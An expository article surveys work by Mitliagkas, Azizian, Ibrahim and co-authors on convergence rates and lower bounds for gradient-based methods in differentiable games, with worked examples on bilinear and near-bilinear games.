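# Ioannis Mitliagkas and Co-authors on Convergence Rates and Lower Bounds for Differentiable Games

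## Differentiable games and the three papers

A differentiable game is an optimization problem with several players. Each player has its own parameters and its own smooth loss, which may depend on every player's parameters, so one player's progress can undo another's. Ordinary minimization is the case with a single player. Theorists have known since the 1980s roughly how fast a method that uses only gradients can solve that case, and which methods are that fast. In 2019, nobody had comparable results for games. Ioannis Mitliagkas, a researcher at the Université de Montréal and the Montreal AI institute Mila, set out with several co-authors to find how fast gradient-based methods can solve games and what limits their speed.

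They published three papers on this. Two circulated as preprints in 2019, and all three appeared in conference proceedings in 2020.

- Azizian, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2020), in *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods*, proved convergence rates for extragradient, a method that looks one step ahead before it moves, and showed that further look-ahead steps cannot improve its rate by much.
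- Ibrahim, Azizian and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Lower Bounds and Conditioning of Differentiable Games*, proved rates that no method in certain broad classes can beat, and drew from the proofs a new condition number for games.
- Azizian, Scieur and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Smooth Games by Manipulating Spectral Shapes*, tied the best possible speed to where a game's eigenvalues lie in the complex plane, and found an optimal method for one important family of games.

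Waïss Azizian, Gauthier Gidel and Mitliagkas co-wrote all three papers. Azizian, of the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, was an intern at Mila for two of them. Adam Ibrahim is first author of the lower-bounds paper. Simon Lacoste-Julien co-wrote the other two, and Damien Scieur co-wrote only the last. The results are best credited jointly. The group started from *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* by Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2019), first released as a preprint in 2018. Much of the vocabulary below also comes from that paper.

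### What counts as a solution

In a game with n players, player i controls a parameter vector wᵢ and tries to lower a loss lᵢ(w₁, …, wₙ), which has continuous second derivatives. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of all players' parameters at which no player can lower its own loss by changing only its own parameters. A local Nash equilibrium requires this only for small changes.

Write ω for all the parameters stacked into one vector. Each player can compute the gradient of its own loss with respect to its own parameters, and stacking those gradients gives the vector field v(ω). A stationary point is an ω* where v(ω*) = 0. The methods in this literature all work by evaluating v:

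- The gradient method moves every player at once: ω_{t+1} = ω_t − ηv(ω_t), with step size η.
- Extragradient takes a trial step, evaluates v there, and applies that value from the original point: ω_{t+1} = ω_t − ηv(ω_t − ηv(ω_t)).
- Momentum adds a multiple β of the last displacement: ω_{t+1} = ω_t − ηv(ω_t) + β(ω_t − ω_{t−1}).

All of the methods stay at a zero of v, and the gradient method can stop only there, which gives the authors a practical reason to look for stationary points. The theoretical reason is that, when the parameters are unconstrained, every Nash equilibrium is a stationary point, because a player with a nonzero gradient could still improve.

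Conversely, a stationary point is a Nash equilibrium if each player's loss is convex in that player's own parameters, because a zero gradient then means the player is already at its minimum. For two players with opposite losses, this is the convex-concave case, which is also the setting of *Min-Max Optimization Is Strictly Easier Than Variational Inequalities* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025). Without convexity, one has to look at the Jacobian ∇v, the matrix of derivatives of v. Its diagonal blocks are the players' own second derivatives, ∇²lᵢ with respect to wᵢ, and its off-diagonal blocks describe how one player's gradient changes with another player's parameters. If the Jacobian at a stationary point is positive definite, its diagonal blocks are too, so each player is at a strict local minimum of its own loss and the point is a local Nash equilibrium.

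A stable point need not be a local Nash equilibrium. Consider min over x, max over y of −x²/2 − 2xy − 3y²/2. Here v = (−x − 2y, 2x + 3y), and both eigenvalues of the Jacobian equal 1, so the gradient method with a small step converges to the origin. But with y held at 0, the first player's loss is −x²/2, and the origin is the worst point that player could pick. Ibrahim and colleagues note that their lower bounds cover such stable points too. It is less clear how much the distinction matters in practice. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* argues that reaching a local Nash equilibrium may matter less than one would expect, since the networks in its experiments performed well at stable stationary points.

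Generative adversarial networks (GANs) got machine learning researchers interested in differentiable games. A GAN is a pair of neural networks. The generator produces artificial examples, such as images, and the discriminator scores examples as real or generated. The discriminator's loss falls when it tells the two apart, and the generator's loss falls when the discriminator fails to do so. In the original formulation, one loss is the negative of the other, so the game is a min-max problem. The version people commonly train uses a different generator loss and is no longer a min-max problem, which is one reason to give each player a separate loss in the theory. *Small-Gain Nash* (2025) lists multi-agent reinforcement learning and economic models as examples alongside adversarial training.

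### The smallest game that goes wrong

Gidel and colleagues describe a GAN so small that one can solve it by hand. All the real data sit at the number 0, the generator always outputs a single number, and the discriminator is linear. What remains is a product of two parameters:

min over x, max over y of xy.

The first player chooses x to minimize xy, and the second chooses y to minimize −xy. The only solution is x = y = 0. The players' gradients are y and −x, so v = (y, −x). Its Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), with eigenvalues ±i.

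One step of the gradient method gives x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx. Square and add, and the cross terms cancel:

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Every step multiplies the distance to the solution by √(1 + η²), which is greater than 1 for any step size η, so a smaller η only slows the divergence. The field v is always perpendicular to the line to the solution, so following it exactly would trace a circle, but a finite step along the tangent lands outside that circle.

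Extragradient first computes the trial point (x − ηy, y + ηx) and uses the field there. The update becomes x′ = (1 − η²)x − ηy and y′ = (1 − η²)y + ηx, and the distance changes by the factor

√((1 − η²)² + η²) = √(1 − η² + η⁴),

which is below 1 for every η between 0 and 1. The trial point has already rotated a little, so the field measured there has a component pointing inwards. With η = 0.5 the gradient method's factor is about 1.118 and extragradient's about 0.901. Extragradient pays for two evaluations of v per step, so the fair comparison is by evaluations: after twenty of them the gradient method is 9.3 times as far from the solution as it began, and extragradient is at 0.35 of its starting distance. The best step size here is 1/√2, with a factor of 0.866. At a more cautious η = 0.1, Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, starts both methods at (1, 1),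 a distance of 1.414, and after two hundred steps finds the gradient method at 3.825 and extragradient at 0.523.

A test on two scalars is nearly enough to tell whether a method converges on bilinear games. In the game min over x, max over y of xᵀAy, where x and y are vectors, the Jacobian is skew-symmetric, and a rotation of the coordinates splits the game into separate two-dimensional pieces, each a copy of the xy game scaled by one singular value of A. *From Scalar Games to Unconstrained Network Zero-Sum Games* (Xue and Bailey, 2026) proves that, for a broad family of gradient-based rules, if all players use the same rule and it converges on every scalar game ωxy, then it converges on every unconstrained bilinear zero-sum game, including games on networks of many players. Divergence on scalar games also carries over to these larger games. The gradient method multiplies the error in a piece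 of strength ω by √(1 + η²ω²), so any such game with a nonzero interaction has starting points from which the method diverges.

### Why eigenvalues give a rate

Extragradient converges linearly on the xy game, meaning that the error after t steps is at most a constant times ρᵗ, for some rate ρ below 1. The error falls exponentially, and the convergence is called linear because the logarithm of the error falls along a straight line. At ρ = 0.901, reducing the error by another factor of ten takes about 22 steps, however small the error already is.

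For a game that is not bilinear, the same analysis works near a solution ω*. One step of a method is a map V that takes the current parameters to the next ones, with V(ω*) = ω*. Close to ω* the map is nearly linear, so each step multiplies the error by approximately the same matrix, the Jacobian of V at ω*. Whether the error shrinks over many steps depends on the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If the spectral radius is below 1, the method converges linearly from any start close enough to ω*, at any rate slightly above the spectral radius. This is a classical theorem that Azizian and colleagues take from Boris Polyak for their acceleration paper. A momentum step depends on two earlier points, so one stacks ω_t and ω_{t−1} into a single vector and applies the theorem to that.

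For the gradient method, the matrix is I − η∇v(ω*), so each eigenvalue λ of the game's Jacobian gives an eigenvalue 1 − ηλ of this matrix. For extragradient, the corresponding eigenvalue is 1 − ηλ + η²λ². Setting λ = ±i gives the two factors from the xy game.

The formula also shows which step sizes are safe. Since |1 − ηλ|² = 1 − 2η Re λ + η²|λ|², the gradient method converges locally exactly when every eigenvalue has a positive real part and η is below the smallest value of 2 Re λ/|λ|². *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (2026) uses this limit in a slightly more general form and cautions that the error shrinks steadily in some suitable norm, which need not be the Euclidean norm. A run can therefore move away from the solution for a while before it converges.

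A small real part next to a large imaginary part therefore slows convergence. For example, adding a little curvature to the xy game gives the objective 0.05x² + xy − 0.05y², with eigenvalues 0.1 ± i. The gradient method now converges, but only for η below 0.198, and its rate at the best step size is about 0.995. Reducing the error by a factor of ten takes about 460 steps. If a minimization problem's Hessian had 0.1 as its only eigenvalue, the same method would solve it in one step with η = 10.

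This analysis is local, so it guarantees nothing about a run that starts far from ω*. Such a guarantee requires assumptions on v everywhere, such as strong monotonicity. Local analysis is still commonly used. For example, *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) analyses the optimizer Adam near an equilibrium by expressing Adam's Jacobian as a quadratic polynomial in the Jacobian of plain gradient dynamics.

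### Methods as polynomials

To bound every method at once, one needs a description that covers them all. The authors get it from games with quadratic losses, for which v is linear: v(ω) = Aω + b, with A the Jacobian. The acceleration paper by Azizian and colleagues defines a first-order method as one whose t-th point is the starting point plus some combination of the field values computed so far, v(ω₀), …, v(ω_{t−1}). Then

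ω_t − ω* = p_t(A)(ω₀ − ω*),

where p_t is a polynomial of degree at most t with p_t(0) = 1.

Shugart and Altschuler give a proof by induction that takes only a few lines. At t = 0 the polynomial is the constant 1. Suppose the claim holds for every earlier point k. Because v(ω*) = 0, the field value at ω_k is A(ω_k − ω*), which is A·p_k(A) applied to the initial error. The new point adds a combination of such terms, with coefficients c_k, to the starting point, so

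p_t(λ) = 1 + Σ c_k λ p_k(λ).

Each term in the sum has degree at most t and vanishes at λ = 0. The condition p_t(0) = 1 means that the error stays unchanged in any direction where the eigenvalue is zero, because the field is flat in that direction and gives the method no information.

The gradient method's polynomial is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ. After an even number t of evaluations, extragradient's polynomial is (1 − ηλ + η²λ²)^{t/2}. Momentum's polynomials satisfy the recursion p_{t+1}(λ) = (1 + β − ηλ)p_t(λ) − βp_{t−1}(λ). Choosing a method means choosing polynomials, and a fast method has polynomials that equal 1 at zero and are tiny at all the eigenvalues of A.

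The definition excludes some methods, such as Adagrad, which rescales each coordinate separately and so leaves the span of the field values. It also treats all players alike, but Shugart and Altschuler prove that methods that update the two players differently can be strictly faster on quadratic min-max problems. The restriction to linear v matters less for lower bounds, because quadratic games belong to the wider classes of smooth games, so a lower bound proved on quadratic games also holds for those classes.

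In minimization, A is a Hessian, so it is symmetric and its eigenvalues are real. For a strongly convex function, they lie on a segment [μ, L] of the positive axis, where μ is the smallest curvature and L the largest, and the polynomial only has to be small on that segment. In a game, the off-diagonal blocks of A need not be transposes of each other, so the eigenvalues can be complex, in which case they come in conjugate pairs. For the bilinear game, they lie on two segments of the imaginary axis, from iσ_min to iσ_max and from −iσ_max to −iσ_min, where σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest singular values of the interaction matrix. If v is strongly monotone with constant μ and changes by at most L times the change in ω, the eigenvalues can lie anywhere with real part at least μ and absolute value at most L. That region is the part of the disc of radius L around zero that lies on or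 to the right of the vertical line through μ, which is a little less than half the disc when μ is small.

Complex eigenvalues are not hard to handle if their exact locations are known. The polynomial 1 + λ² equals 1 at zero and vanishes at ±i, the eigenvalues of the xy game, so some method must solve that game exactly in two evaluations. The method takes a gradient step with η = 1 to reach ω₁, then sets ω₂ = ω₀ + v(ω₀) − v(ω₁). From (1, 1) the field is (1, −1), the trial point is (0, 2), the field there is (2, 0), and ω₂ is (0, 0). The problem becomes hard when the eigenvalues could be anywhere in a region, because one polynomial of limited degree then has to be small on all of it.

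## Convergence proofs for extragradient and related methods

Give each player in the xy game a little curvature, so that the game becomes

min over x, max over y of (ε/2)(x² − y²) + xy, with ε > 0.

At ε = 0 this is the bilinear game, where extragradient had a proven linear rate long before 2019. Those proofs relied on the structure of bilinear games and did not apply to positive ε. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019), for example, analyses extragradient with up to four different step sizes, but only on bilinear games. For positive ε the game is strongly monotone with μ = ε, and other proofs applied, but the rate they guaranteed tended to 1 as ε went to 0. So extragradient had a good guarantee at ε = 0 and a very weak one at ε = 0.001, although the two games are nearly identical.

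In *A Tight and Unified Analysis*, Azizian and colleagues filled a gap in the convergence proofs with a single analysis that covers bilinear games, strongly monotone games, and the settings between them.

### Why rotation slows the gradient method

They begin with the gradient method. Since Re(1/λ) = Re λ/|λ|², its squared error factor along an eigenvalue λ is

|1 − ηλ|² = 1 − η|λ|²(2 Re(1/λ) − η).

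Suppose every eigenvalue at the solution has a positive real part, and set η to the smallest value of Re(1/λ). The bracket is then at least Re(1/λ), so the subtracted term is at least η Re λ. This gives an upper bound on the spectral radius ρ, which follows from a slightly sharper result of Gidel and colleagues:

ρ² ≤ 1 − min Re(1/λ) · min Re λ.

For the other direction, recall that the method diverges for steps above 2 min Re(1/λ). Any smaller step has |1 − ηλ|² ≥ 1 − 2η Re λ. So for every step size,

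ρ² ≥ 1 − 4 min Re(1/λ) · min Re λ.

These two bounds make up Theorem 3. When convergence is slow, they fix the number of steps to within a factor of about four.

In minimization the eigenvalues are real, and the product of the two minima is μ/L. For a complex pair a ± bi the product is a²/(a² + b²), so a small real part slows convergence both by forcing a small step size η and by reducing the gain per step, which is proportional to η Re λ. On strongly monotone games in general, with κ = L/μ, the gradient method needs a number of steps proportional to κ². *A Unified Analysis of First-Order Methods for Smooth Games* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2020) gives √(1 − 1/κ²) as a lower bound on its rate, and the game above attains that value exactly.

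Theorem 3 also left an oddity in the existing theory, in that the gradient method now had a better convergence guarantee than extragradient on some games. In the game 0.1x² + xy, for example, only the first player has curvature. The eigenvalues are 0.1 ± 0.995i, and the real part of each is half of that player's curvature. The gradient method therefore converges, with a squared error factor of 0.99 at its best step size. But v is not strongly monotone, since the second player's loss is linear in y, so the standard guarantee for extragradient, a squared factor of 1 − μ/(4L), equals 1 and doesn't establish convergence.

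### Extragradient as an approximate proximal point step

Write e for the current error and A for the Jacobian at the solution. To first order, extragradient's trial point has error (I − ηA)e, and the field there is A(I − ηA)e. The new error is

e − ηA(I − ηA)e = (I − ηA + η²A²)e,

which is where the factor 1 − ηλ + η²λ² comes from. For an imaginary eigenvalue ib this is 1 − η²b² − iηb. The η²λ² term has pulled the real part below 1, which the gradient method cannot do.

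It helps to compare this with the proximal point method, which uses the field at the point where the step will land:

ω_{t+1} = ω_t − ηv(ω_{t+1}).

The proximal point method's error factor is 1/(1 + ηλ). If λ is nonzero and its real part is not negative, the absolute value of 1 + ηλ exceeds 1, so the method converges for every step size η, and arbitrarily fast for large ones. But ω_{t+1} appears on both sides of the update, so each step requires solving an equation. One can try to solve it by starting from z = ω_t and repeatedly replacing z with ω_t − ηv(z). One replacement gives the gradient method and two give extragradient. Azizian and colleagues study k replacements, which they call k-extrapolation. More replacements bring z closer to the proximal point only if η is below 1/max |λ|, which is why extragradient cannot use the proximal method's very large steps.

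How close is extragradient after only two replacements? The factors are partial sums of a geometric series, so

- the gradient method's factor is 1 − ηλ = (1 − (ηλ)²)/(1 + ηλ);
- extragradient's factor is 1 − ηλ + η²λ² = (1 + (ηλ)³)/(1 + ηλ).

When |ηλ| is at most 1/4, extragradient's factor differs from the proximal method's by at most 1 part in 64. The gradient method's factor has a relative difference of order |ηλ|², which is the same order as the proximal method's reduction in error per step when λ is imaginary. At λ = ±i, a proximal step divides the error by √(1 + η²), while a gradient step multiplies it by the same factor.

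Theorem 4 turns this comparison into a rate. Suppose no eigenvalue has a negative real part and η is at most 1/(4 max |λ|). Then for every k ≥ 2,

ρ² ≤ 1 − min over λ of (2η Re λ + (7/16)η²|λ|²)/|1 + ηλ|².

The exact expression for the proximal point method is the same with 1 in place of 7/16. At the largest allowed step, η = 1/(4 max |λ|), the bound simplifies to

ρ² ≤ 1 − ¼ · [min Re λ / max |λ| + (1/16) · min |λ|² / max |λ|²].

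The ratio min Re λ / max |λ| measures curvature. It corresponds to μ/L in minimization and is zero for bilinear games. The ratio min |λ|² / max |λ|² is positive even without curvature, as long as the players interact in every direction. For a bilinear game with an invertible square matrix, it equals σ_min²/σ_max², which recovers the known type of bilinear rate. The bound adds the two contributions, so neither has to be large on its own.

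### A game between the extremes

For the game (ε/2)(x² − y²) + xy with ε = 0.01, the field is v = (0.01x + y, 0.01y − x). Its Jacobian has eigenvalues 0.01 ± i, both with |λ|² = 1.0001.

The gradient method's squared factor is 1 − 0.02η + 1.0001η², which is smallest at η ≈ 0.01, where it equals 1/1.0001 ≈ 0.9999. For extragradient with η = 1/4, the eigenvalue map gives 0.9350 − 0.2488i, whose squared absolute value is 0.9361. Theorem 4's simplified bound gives 1 − ¼(0.0100 + 0.0625) ≈ 0.9819, and a guarantee from strong monotonicity alone gives 1 − 0.01/4 = 0.9975. The strong monotonicity guarantee is still in use. *A Unifying View of Anchoring via Operator-Side Tikhonov Regularization* (2026) includes a lemma under which each extragradient step with η ≤ 1/(4L) multiplies the error by at most 1 − ημ/2, whose square is also about 0.9975 here.

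| | Squared error factor per step | Steps to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient method, best step size | 0.9999 | about 46,000 |
| Extragradient, η = 1/4 | 0.936 | 70 |
| Guarantee for extragradient from Theorem 4 | 0.982 | 252 |
| Guarantee for extragradient from strong monotonicity alone | 0.9975 | 1,840 |

Extragradient's 70 steps take 140 evaluations of v. The bound from Theorem 4 overstates the work by a factor of 3.6, while a bound based on strong monotonicity alone overstates it by a factor of 26. The latter overstatement grows without limit as ε goes to 0, while extragradient's true convergence factor rises only to 0.941.

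The example favors extragradient because both eigenvalues have the same magnitude. Both minima in the simplified bound are taken over all the eigenvalues, so one small eigenvalue can make both small and weaken the bound. Suppose one player has an extra parameter that interacts with nothing and has curvature 0.01. This adds a real eigenvalue of 0.01, min |λ|² falls to 0.0001, and the bound goes back to about 0.9975. Extragradient does slow down in that case, since at η = 1/4 its squared factor along the new direction is 0.995.

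### Why more look-ahead helps little

If two replacements approximate the proximal point well, ten should do it better. Theorem 5 limits what they can gain. It covers every method that uses only the last iterate and whose update, on a game with linear v, is

ω_{t+1} = ω_t + N(A)v(ω_t),

where N is a real polynomial of degree at most k − 1. This includes k-extrapolation, versions with a different step size for each look-ahead, and repeated cycles of k gradient steps. One update multiplies the error by p(A), where p(λ) = 1 + λN(λ) has degree at most k, and t updates multiply it by p(A)ᵗ.

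In high enough dimension, and for k of at least 3 in minimization and at least 6 in bilinear games, Azizian and colleagues construct

- a convex quadratic minimization problem with curvatures between μ and L, on which every such method has ρ ≥ 1 − (4k³/π)(μ/L);
- a bilinear game with singular values between γ and L, on which every such method has ρ ≥ 1 − (k³/2π)(γ²/L²).

For the minimization problem, the eigenvalues are at cosine-spaced points in [μ, L], plus one more near the lower end. No polynomial of degree k that equals 1 at zero can be very small at all of these points. The bilinear result follows by a short reduction. At an eigenvalue iσ, the real part of p(iσ) contains only even powers of σ, so it is a polynomial in σ² of about half the degree of p. Solving the bilinear game is therefore at least as hard as minimizing with curvatures between γ² and L², and the ratio L/γ appears squared.

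With k fixed, the number of steps must grow in proportion to L/μ on the minimization problem and to L²/γ² on the bilinear game. Extragradient achieves both, so further look-ahead can improve only the constant, though possibly by a large factor. For k = 3, the theorem rules out rates below about 1 − 34μ/L, while extragradient's guarantee is about 1 − μ/(8L), and the gap grows as k³. The theorem does not cover methods with memory, but Shugart and Altschuler prove that even these need on the order of L/μ steps on strongly monotone quadratic games if they treat the players alike.

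Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Min-Max Optimization via Power-Law Stepsizes*, let extragradient's step size vary over time on bilinear games. They allow singular values arbitrarily close to zero, which rules out a uniform linear rate, and measure the norm of v after T steps. With a fixed step size, the worst case falls like 1/√T, because the method has barely reduced the error in directions with singular values below about 1/√T. Their schedule mixes many small steps with a few very large ones. The large steps reduce the error in directions with small singular values but temporarily increase it in directions with large ones, and the small steps then reverse that increase. This improves the rate to nearly 1/T^{2/3}, and they prove that no schedule does much better if the trial step and the update share a step size. With two different step sizes, the norm falls almost like 1/T,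 close to the best possible for any first-order method. The conclusion that only constants can improve therefore holds for a fixed k but not for a schedule that keeps changing.

### Guarantees from any starting point

Theorem 4 is a local guarantee, except when v is linear. To cover every start in nonlinear games, Azizian and colleagues use three constants:

- μ ≥ 0, the strong monotonicity constant, which may now be zero;
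- L, the Lipschitz constant of v;
- γ > 0, a lower bound on the smallest singular value of ∇v(ω) at every ω.

The condition on γ is equivalent to ‖v(ω) − v(ω′)‖ ≥ γ‖ω − ω′‖ for all pairs of points, so the field cannot be small far from the solution. A strongly monotone game satisfies it with γ at least μ, and a bilinear game with an invertible square matrix satisfies it with γ = σ_min. The idea comes from a 1995 paper by Paul Tseng, who used a slightly weaker condition to prove linear convergence of extragradient.

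Theorem 6 states that for η ≤ 1/(4L), extragradient satisfies

‖ω_t − ω*‖² ≤ (1 − ημ − (7/16)η²γ²)ᵗ ‖ω₀ − ω*‖².

The key step of the proof bounds the squared error after one update by (1 − ημ)‖ω₀ − ω*‖² − (7/16)‖ω₀ − ω₁‖², where ω₁ is the trial point. Without the negative term, this is the standard guarantee. The negative term adds the contribution from γ, because the trial step has length η‖v(ω₀)‖, which is at least ηγ‖ω₀ − ω*‖. On the game with ε = 0.01, the resulting factor is 0.970, which is better than the one from the simplified form of Theorem 4 because the simplification loses part of the constant.

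The global guarantee is generally weaker than the local one. Its constants must hold at every point, including points the iterates never reach. Even when the Jacobian is the same everywhere, μ, γ and L only bound the eigenvalues, with μ ≤ Re λ and γ ≤ |λ| ≤ L. In the game 0.1x² + xy, the eigenvalues have real part 0.1 and absolute value 1, but μ = 0, γ ≈ 0.905 and L ≈ 1.105. At the largest step each theorem allows, the simplified local bound is 0.959 and the simplified global bound is 0.990.

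The condition γ > 0 also fails for a bilinear game whose players have different numbers of parameters, because some directions then have no interaction. The solutions then form a subspace, and the paper uses a separate spectral argument to show that extragradient still converges linearly to one of them, with the smallest nonzero singular value in place of σ_min. *Extragradient and Past Extragradient Methods for (L₀,L₁)-Lipschitz Variational Inequalities* (2026) relaxes the Lipschitz assumption by letting v change faster where v is larger, and still proves linear convergence on strongly monotone problems.

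Whether γ improves the guarantee much depends on the game, and Azizian and colleagues checked this on random ones. They generated two-player games whose Jacobian has blocks S₁ and A in the top row and −Aᵀ and S₂ in the bottom row. The entries of A came from a normal distribution. S₁ and S₂ were randomly rotated matrices with chi-squared eigenvalues. For each game they computed

ημ / (ημ + η²γ²/16), with η = 1/(4L).

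A value near 0 means γ improves the guarantee a lot, and a value near 1 means it hardly matters. The game with ε = 0.01 would have a value of 0.39. In one set of runs, the players had 500 parameters in total, split between them in varying proportions. In the second set, one player had 100 parameters and the other had a varying number. Each histogram covers 500 games.

The paper reports the histograms without summary figures. The authors interpret them as showing that γ improves the guarantee in many of the games unless one player has very few parameters, and that the improvement is greatest when the two players are about the same size. This is probably because an unbalanced game has directions in which the players don't interact, where only curvature can contribute to γ. The ratio uses η²γ²/16, while the corresponding term in Theorem 6 is seven times as large, so the ratio understates the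 improvement. The experiment compares two formulas without running extragradient, so it provides no evidence about how tight either guarantee is.

### Optimistic gradient and consensus optimization

Optimistic gradient avoids extragradient's second evaluation by reusing the previous value of the field:

ω_{t+1} = ω_t − 2ηv(ω_t) + ηv(ω_{t−1}).

Under the same assumptions and for the same step sizes, Theorem 7 bounds the squared error of optimistic gradient by 2(1 − ημ − η²γ²/8)^{t+1} times the initial squared error. For the game with ε = 0.01 and η = 1/4, the guaranteed factor is about 0.990 per step, but the true factor is 0.928. The true factor is the squared absolute value of the larger root of z² − (1 − 2ηλ)z − ηλ = 0, the characteristic equation of the error recursion. Optimistic gradient therefore needs about 61 evaluations to cut the error tenfold, compared with 140 for extragradient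 at the same step size.

Later work improved parts of this result. de Montbrun and Renault (2022), in *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games*, found exactly which step sizes make the method converge on zero-sum bilinear games, the best step size, and its rate. For strongly monotone games, Zhang and colleagues derived a slightly better global rate by solving a small semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem that a computer can often solve when a derivation by hand is too hard. When they added noise to evaluations of v that grows in proportion to the field, the number of steps they could guarantee for optimistic gradient rose from order κ to order κ², the same as for the gradient method, but an algorithm that evaluates the field twice on each batch of data kept its advantage.

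Consensus optimization adds a pull towards points where the field is small. With H(ω) = ½‖v(ω)‖², its update is

ω_{t+1} = ω_t − αv(ω_t) − β∇H(ω_t).

Computing ∇H = (∇v)ᵀv requires multiplying the Jacobian's transpose by a vector, which takes about as much compute as two gradient evaluations. In the xy game, H is ½(x² + y²), so the extra term points directly toward the solution.

Theorem 8 gives a global rate for H, assuming that ∇H is Lipschitz with constant L_H². The formula as printed cannot be right. For v(ω) = ω it gives a factor of −1/2, although H is never negative. The proof in the appendix does lead to a valid factor, for α = (μ + √(μ² + 2γ²))/(4L_H²) and β = 1/(2L_H²):

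1 − [μ² + μ√(μ² + 2γ²) + γ²]/(4L_H²).

For ε = 0.01 this is 0.746 per step, far better than the guarantees for extragradient and optimistic gradient. Consensus optimization does worse when convergence depends on curvature. On a quadratic minimization problem, γ = μ and L_H = L, so its guarantee requires order (L/μ)² steps, compared with order L/μ for extragradient.

Players can get a similar pull toward the equilibrium from gradients alone. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, show that the plain gradient method converges on bilinear games if its step sizes vary over time, differ between players and are sometimes negative. All three properties are necessary. In the xy game, if x takes a step of size h while y takes one of size −h, and the players then swap step sizes, the point moves from (x, y) to (x − hy, y − hx) and then to ((1 −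 h²)x, (1 − h²)y). These two steps give the same result as one step of consensus optimization with α = 0 and β = h².

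## Proofs of how fast any method can be

A lower bound shows how far a convergence guarantee could still improve. Proving one takes only a single hard game, whereas a guarantee has to hold for every game in a class. Ibrahim and colleagues found few useful lower bounds in the earlier literature on saddle-point problems. The ones they cite fall like 1/t or 1/t² and hold for a limited number of steps, so nobody could compare them with a linear rate. The previous section's bound on repeated extrapolation does concern linear rates, but it does not cover methods with memory, including momentum.

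### The domino argument

Yurii Nesterov's lower bound for minimization uses a problem in which information spreads by one coordinate per step. Ibrahim and colleagues build a game with the same property:

min over x, max over y of c·xᵀMy + (μ₁/2)‖x‖² − (μ₂/2)‖y‖², plus linear terms in x₁ and y₁.

Here x and y are infinite sequences whose squares have a finite sum. The matrix M has the constant a₀ on its diagonal, the constant a₁ just above it, and zeros elsewhere. Each coordinate of one player therefore interacts only with the same coordinate of the other player and one of that coordinate's neighbors. If all parameters start at 0, the linear terms move the first coordinates, which then move the second, and so on.

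The argument covers every method that satisfies the two-step linear span assumption. Write v(ω) = Aω + b, as before. The point ω_t must equal the starting point plus a linear combination of

- the earlier points ω_k,
- the vectors Aω_k and A²ω_k,
- the vectors b and Ab.

The terms with A² let a step of extragradient, which evaluates v twice, count as one step. The gradient method and momentum also qualify, as do versions in which the players take turns or use different step sizes. After t steps of any such method, each player has at most t + 1 nonzero coordinates.

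The solution, however, has infinitely many. Take a₀ = 1 and a₁ = −1, set v to zero and eliminate y. What remains is

x_{i+1} − (2 + μ₁μ₂/c²)x_i + x_{i−1} = 0.

The solutions of this recurrence are powers of two numbers whose product is 1. Only the smaller number, χ, gives a sequence with a finite sum of squares, so x_i is proportional to χⁱ. After t steps, the coordinates that the method has not reached contribute an error of χ^{t+1} times the initial distance, whatever values the method gave the other coordinates.

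Working out χ gives Proposition 2, which the authors call the naive bound:

ρ ≥ 1 − 2/(√(κ² + 1) + 1), with κ = L₁₂/√(μ₁μ₂).

L₁₂ is the largest singular value of the interaction matrix, here 2c, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the two players' curvatures. The same κ appears in several earlier convergence guarantees. Extragradient converges linearly on bilinear games, although the bound suggests that no method does, since κ goes to infinity and the bound on ρ goes to 1 as the curvatures go to 0.

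There is no contradiction, because the hard game has interactions of every strength down to zero. Without curvature, nothing pulls the weakly interacting directions towards the solution. The bound is correct, but its κ omits μ₁₂, the smallest singular value of the interaction matrix, so κ is an inaccurate measure of difficulty for every game in which μ₁₂ is positive.

### A condition number for games

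The repair is to choose a₀ and a₁ so that the singular values of the interaction matrix run from μ₁₂ to L₁₂. With c = 1, this requires a₀ = (L₁₂ + μ₁₂)/2 and a₁ = (μ₁₂ − L₁₂)/2. The rest of the argument goes through as before and gives Theorem 3 of the lower-bounds paper:

ρ ≥ 1 − 2/(κ + 1), with κ² = (L₁₂² + μ₁μ₂)/(μ₁₂² + μ₁μ₂).

The theorem includes a square root in κ, though the last lines of its proof in the appendix omit it. When μ₁₂ = 0, the bound reduces to the naive one. When both curvatures are 0, κ is L₁₂/μ₁₂, which is finite for any bilinear game whose interaction matrix is square and invertible. If μ₁ = μ₂, the Jacobian's eigenvalues are μ₁ ± iσ for each singular value σ, and κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue magnitude to the smallest.

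For a bilinear game with singular values from 1 to 10, κ = 10 and ρ is at least 9/11, or about 0.818, so no method in the class can guarantee a tenfold reduction of the error in fewer than about 11 steps. Extragradient with its best fixed step size needs about 470 steps, because its number of steps grows like κ² on bilinear games, while the lower bound grows only like κ. This gap left room for a much faster method, which the next section describes. Adding curvature with μ₁ = μ₂ = 1 and keeping the same interactions makes the problem easier, lowering κ to 7.1.

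The theorem has two weaknesses. First, its hard game is infinite-dimensional, and with finitely many coordinates the argument stops working once the method has reached all of them. Second, each player in the hard game has the same curvature in every direction. The largest curvatures, L₁ and L₂, therefore do not appear in κ, even though the ratio L/μ determines how hard a minimization problem is. The authors tried hard games with varying curvature but found no usable closed form.

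### What later work matched

Zhang, Hong and Zhang (2019), in *On Lower Iteration Complexity Bounds for the Convex Concave Saddle Point Problems*, dealt with both weaknesses in parallel work. They start from the same hard game as the naive bound but give it finitely many coordinates, with the number growing with the number of steps they want to rule out. For methods that use only gradients they then let the curvature vary too. Reaching an error ε takes a number of steps of order

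√(L₁/μ₁ + L₁₂²/(μ₁μ₂) + L₂/μ₂) · log(1/ε).

The first and last terms are those each player would face alone, and the middle term comes from the interaction between the players. If the players' objectives are coupled only through a bilinear term, the middle term remains even for methods that can solve each player's own regularized problem exactly. The lower bound also holds without the span assumption, because the hard game can be rotated so that a method gains nothing from leaving the span.

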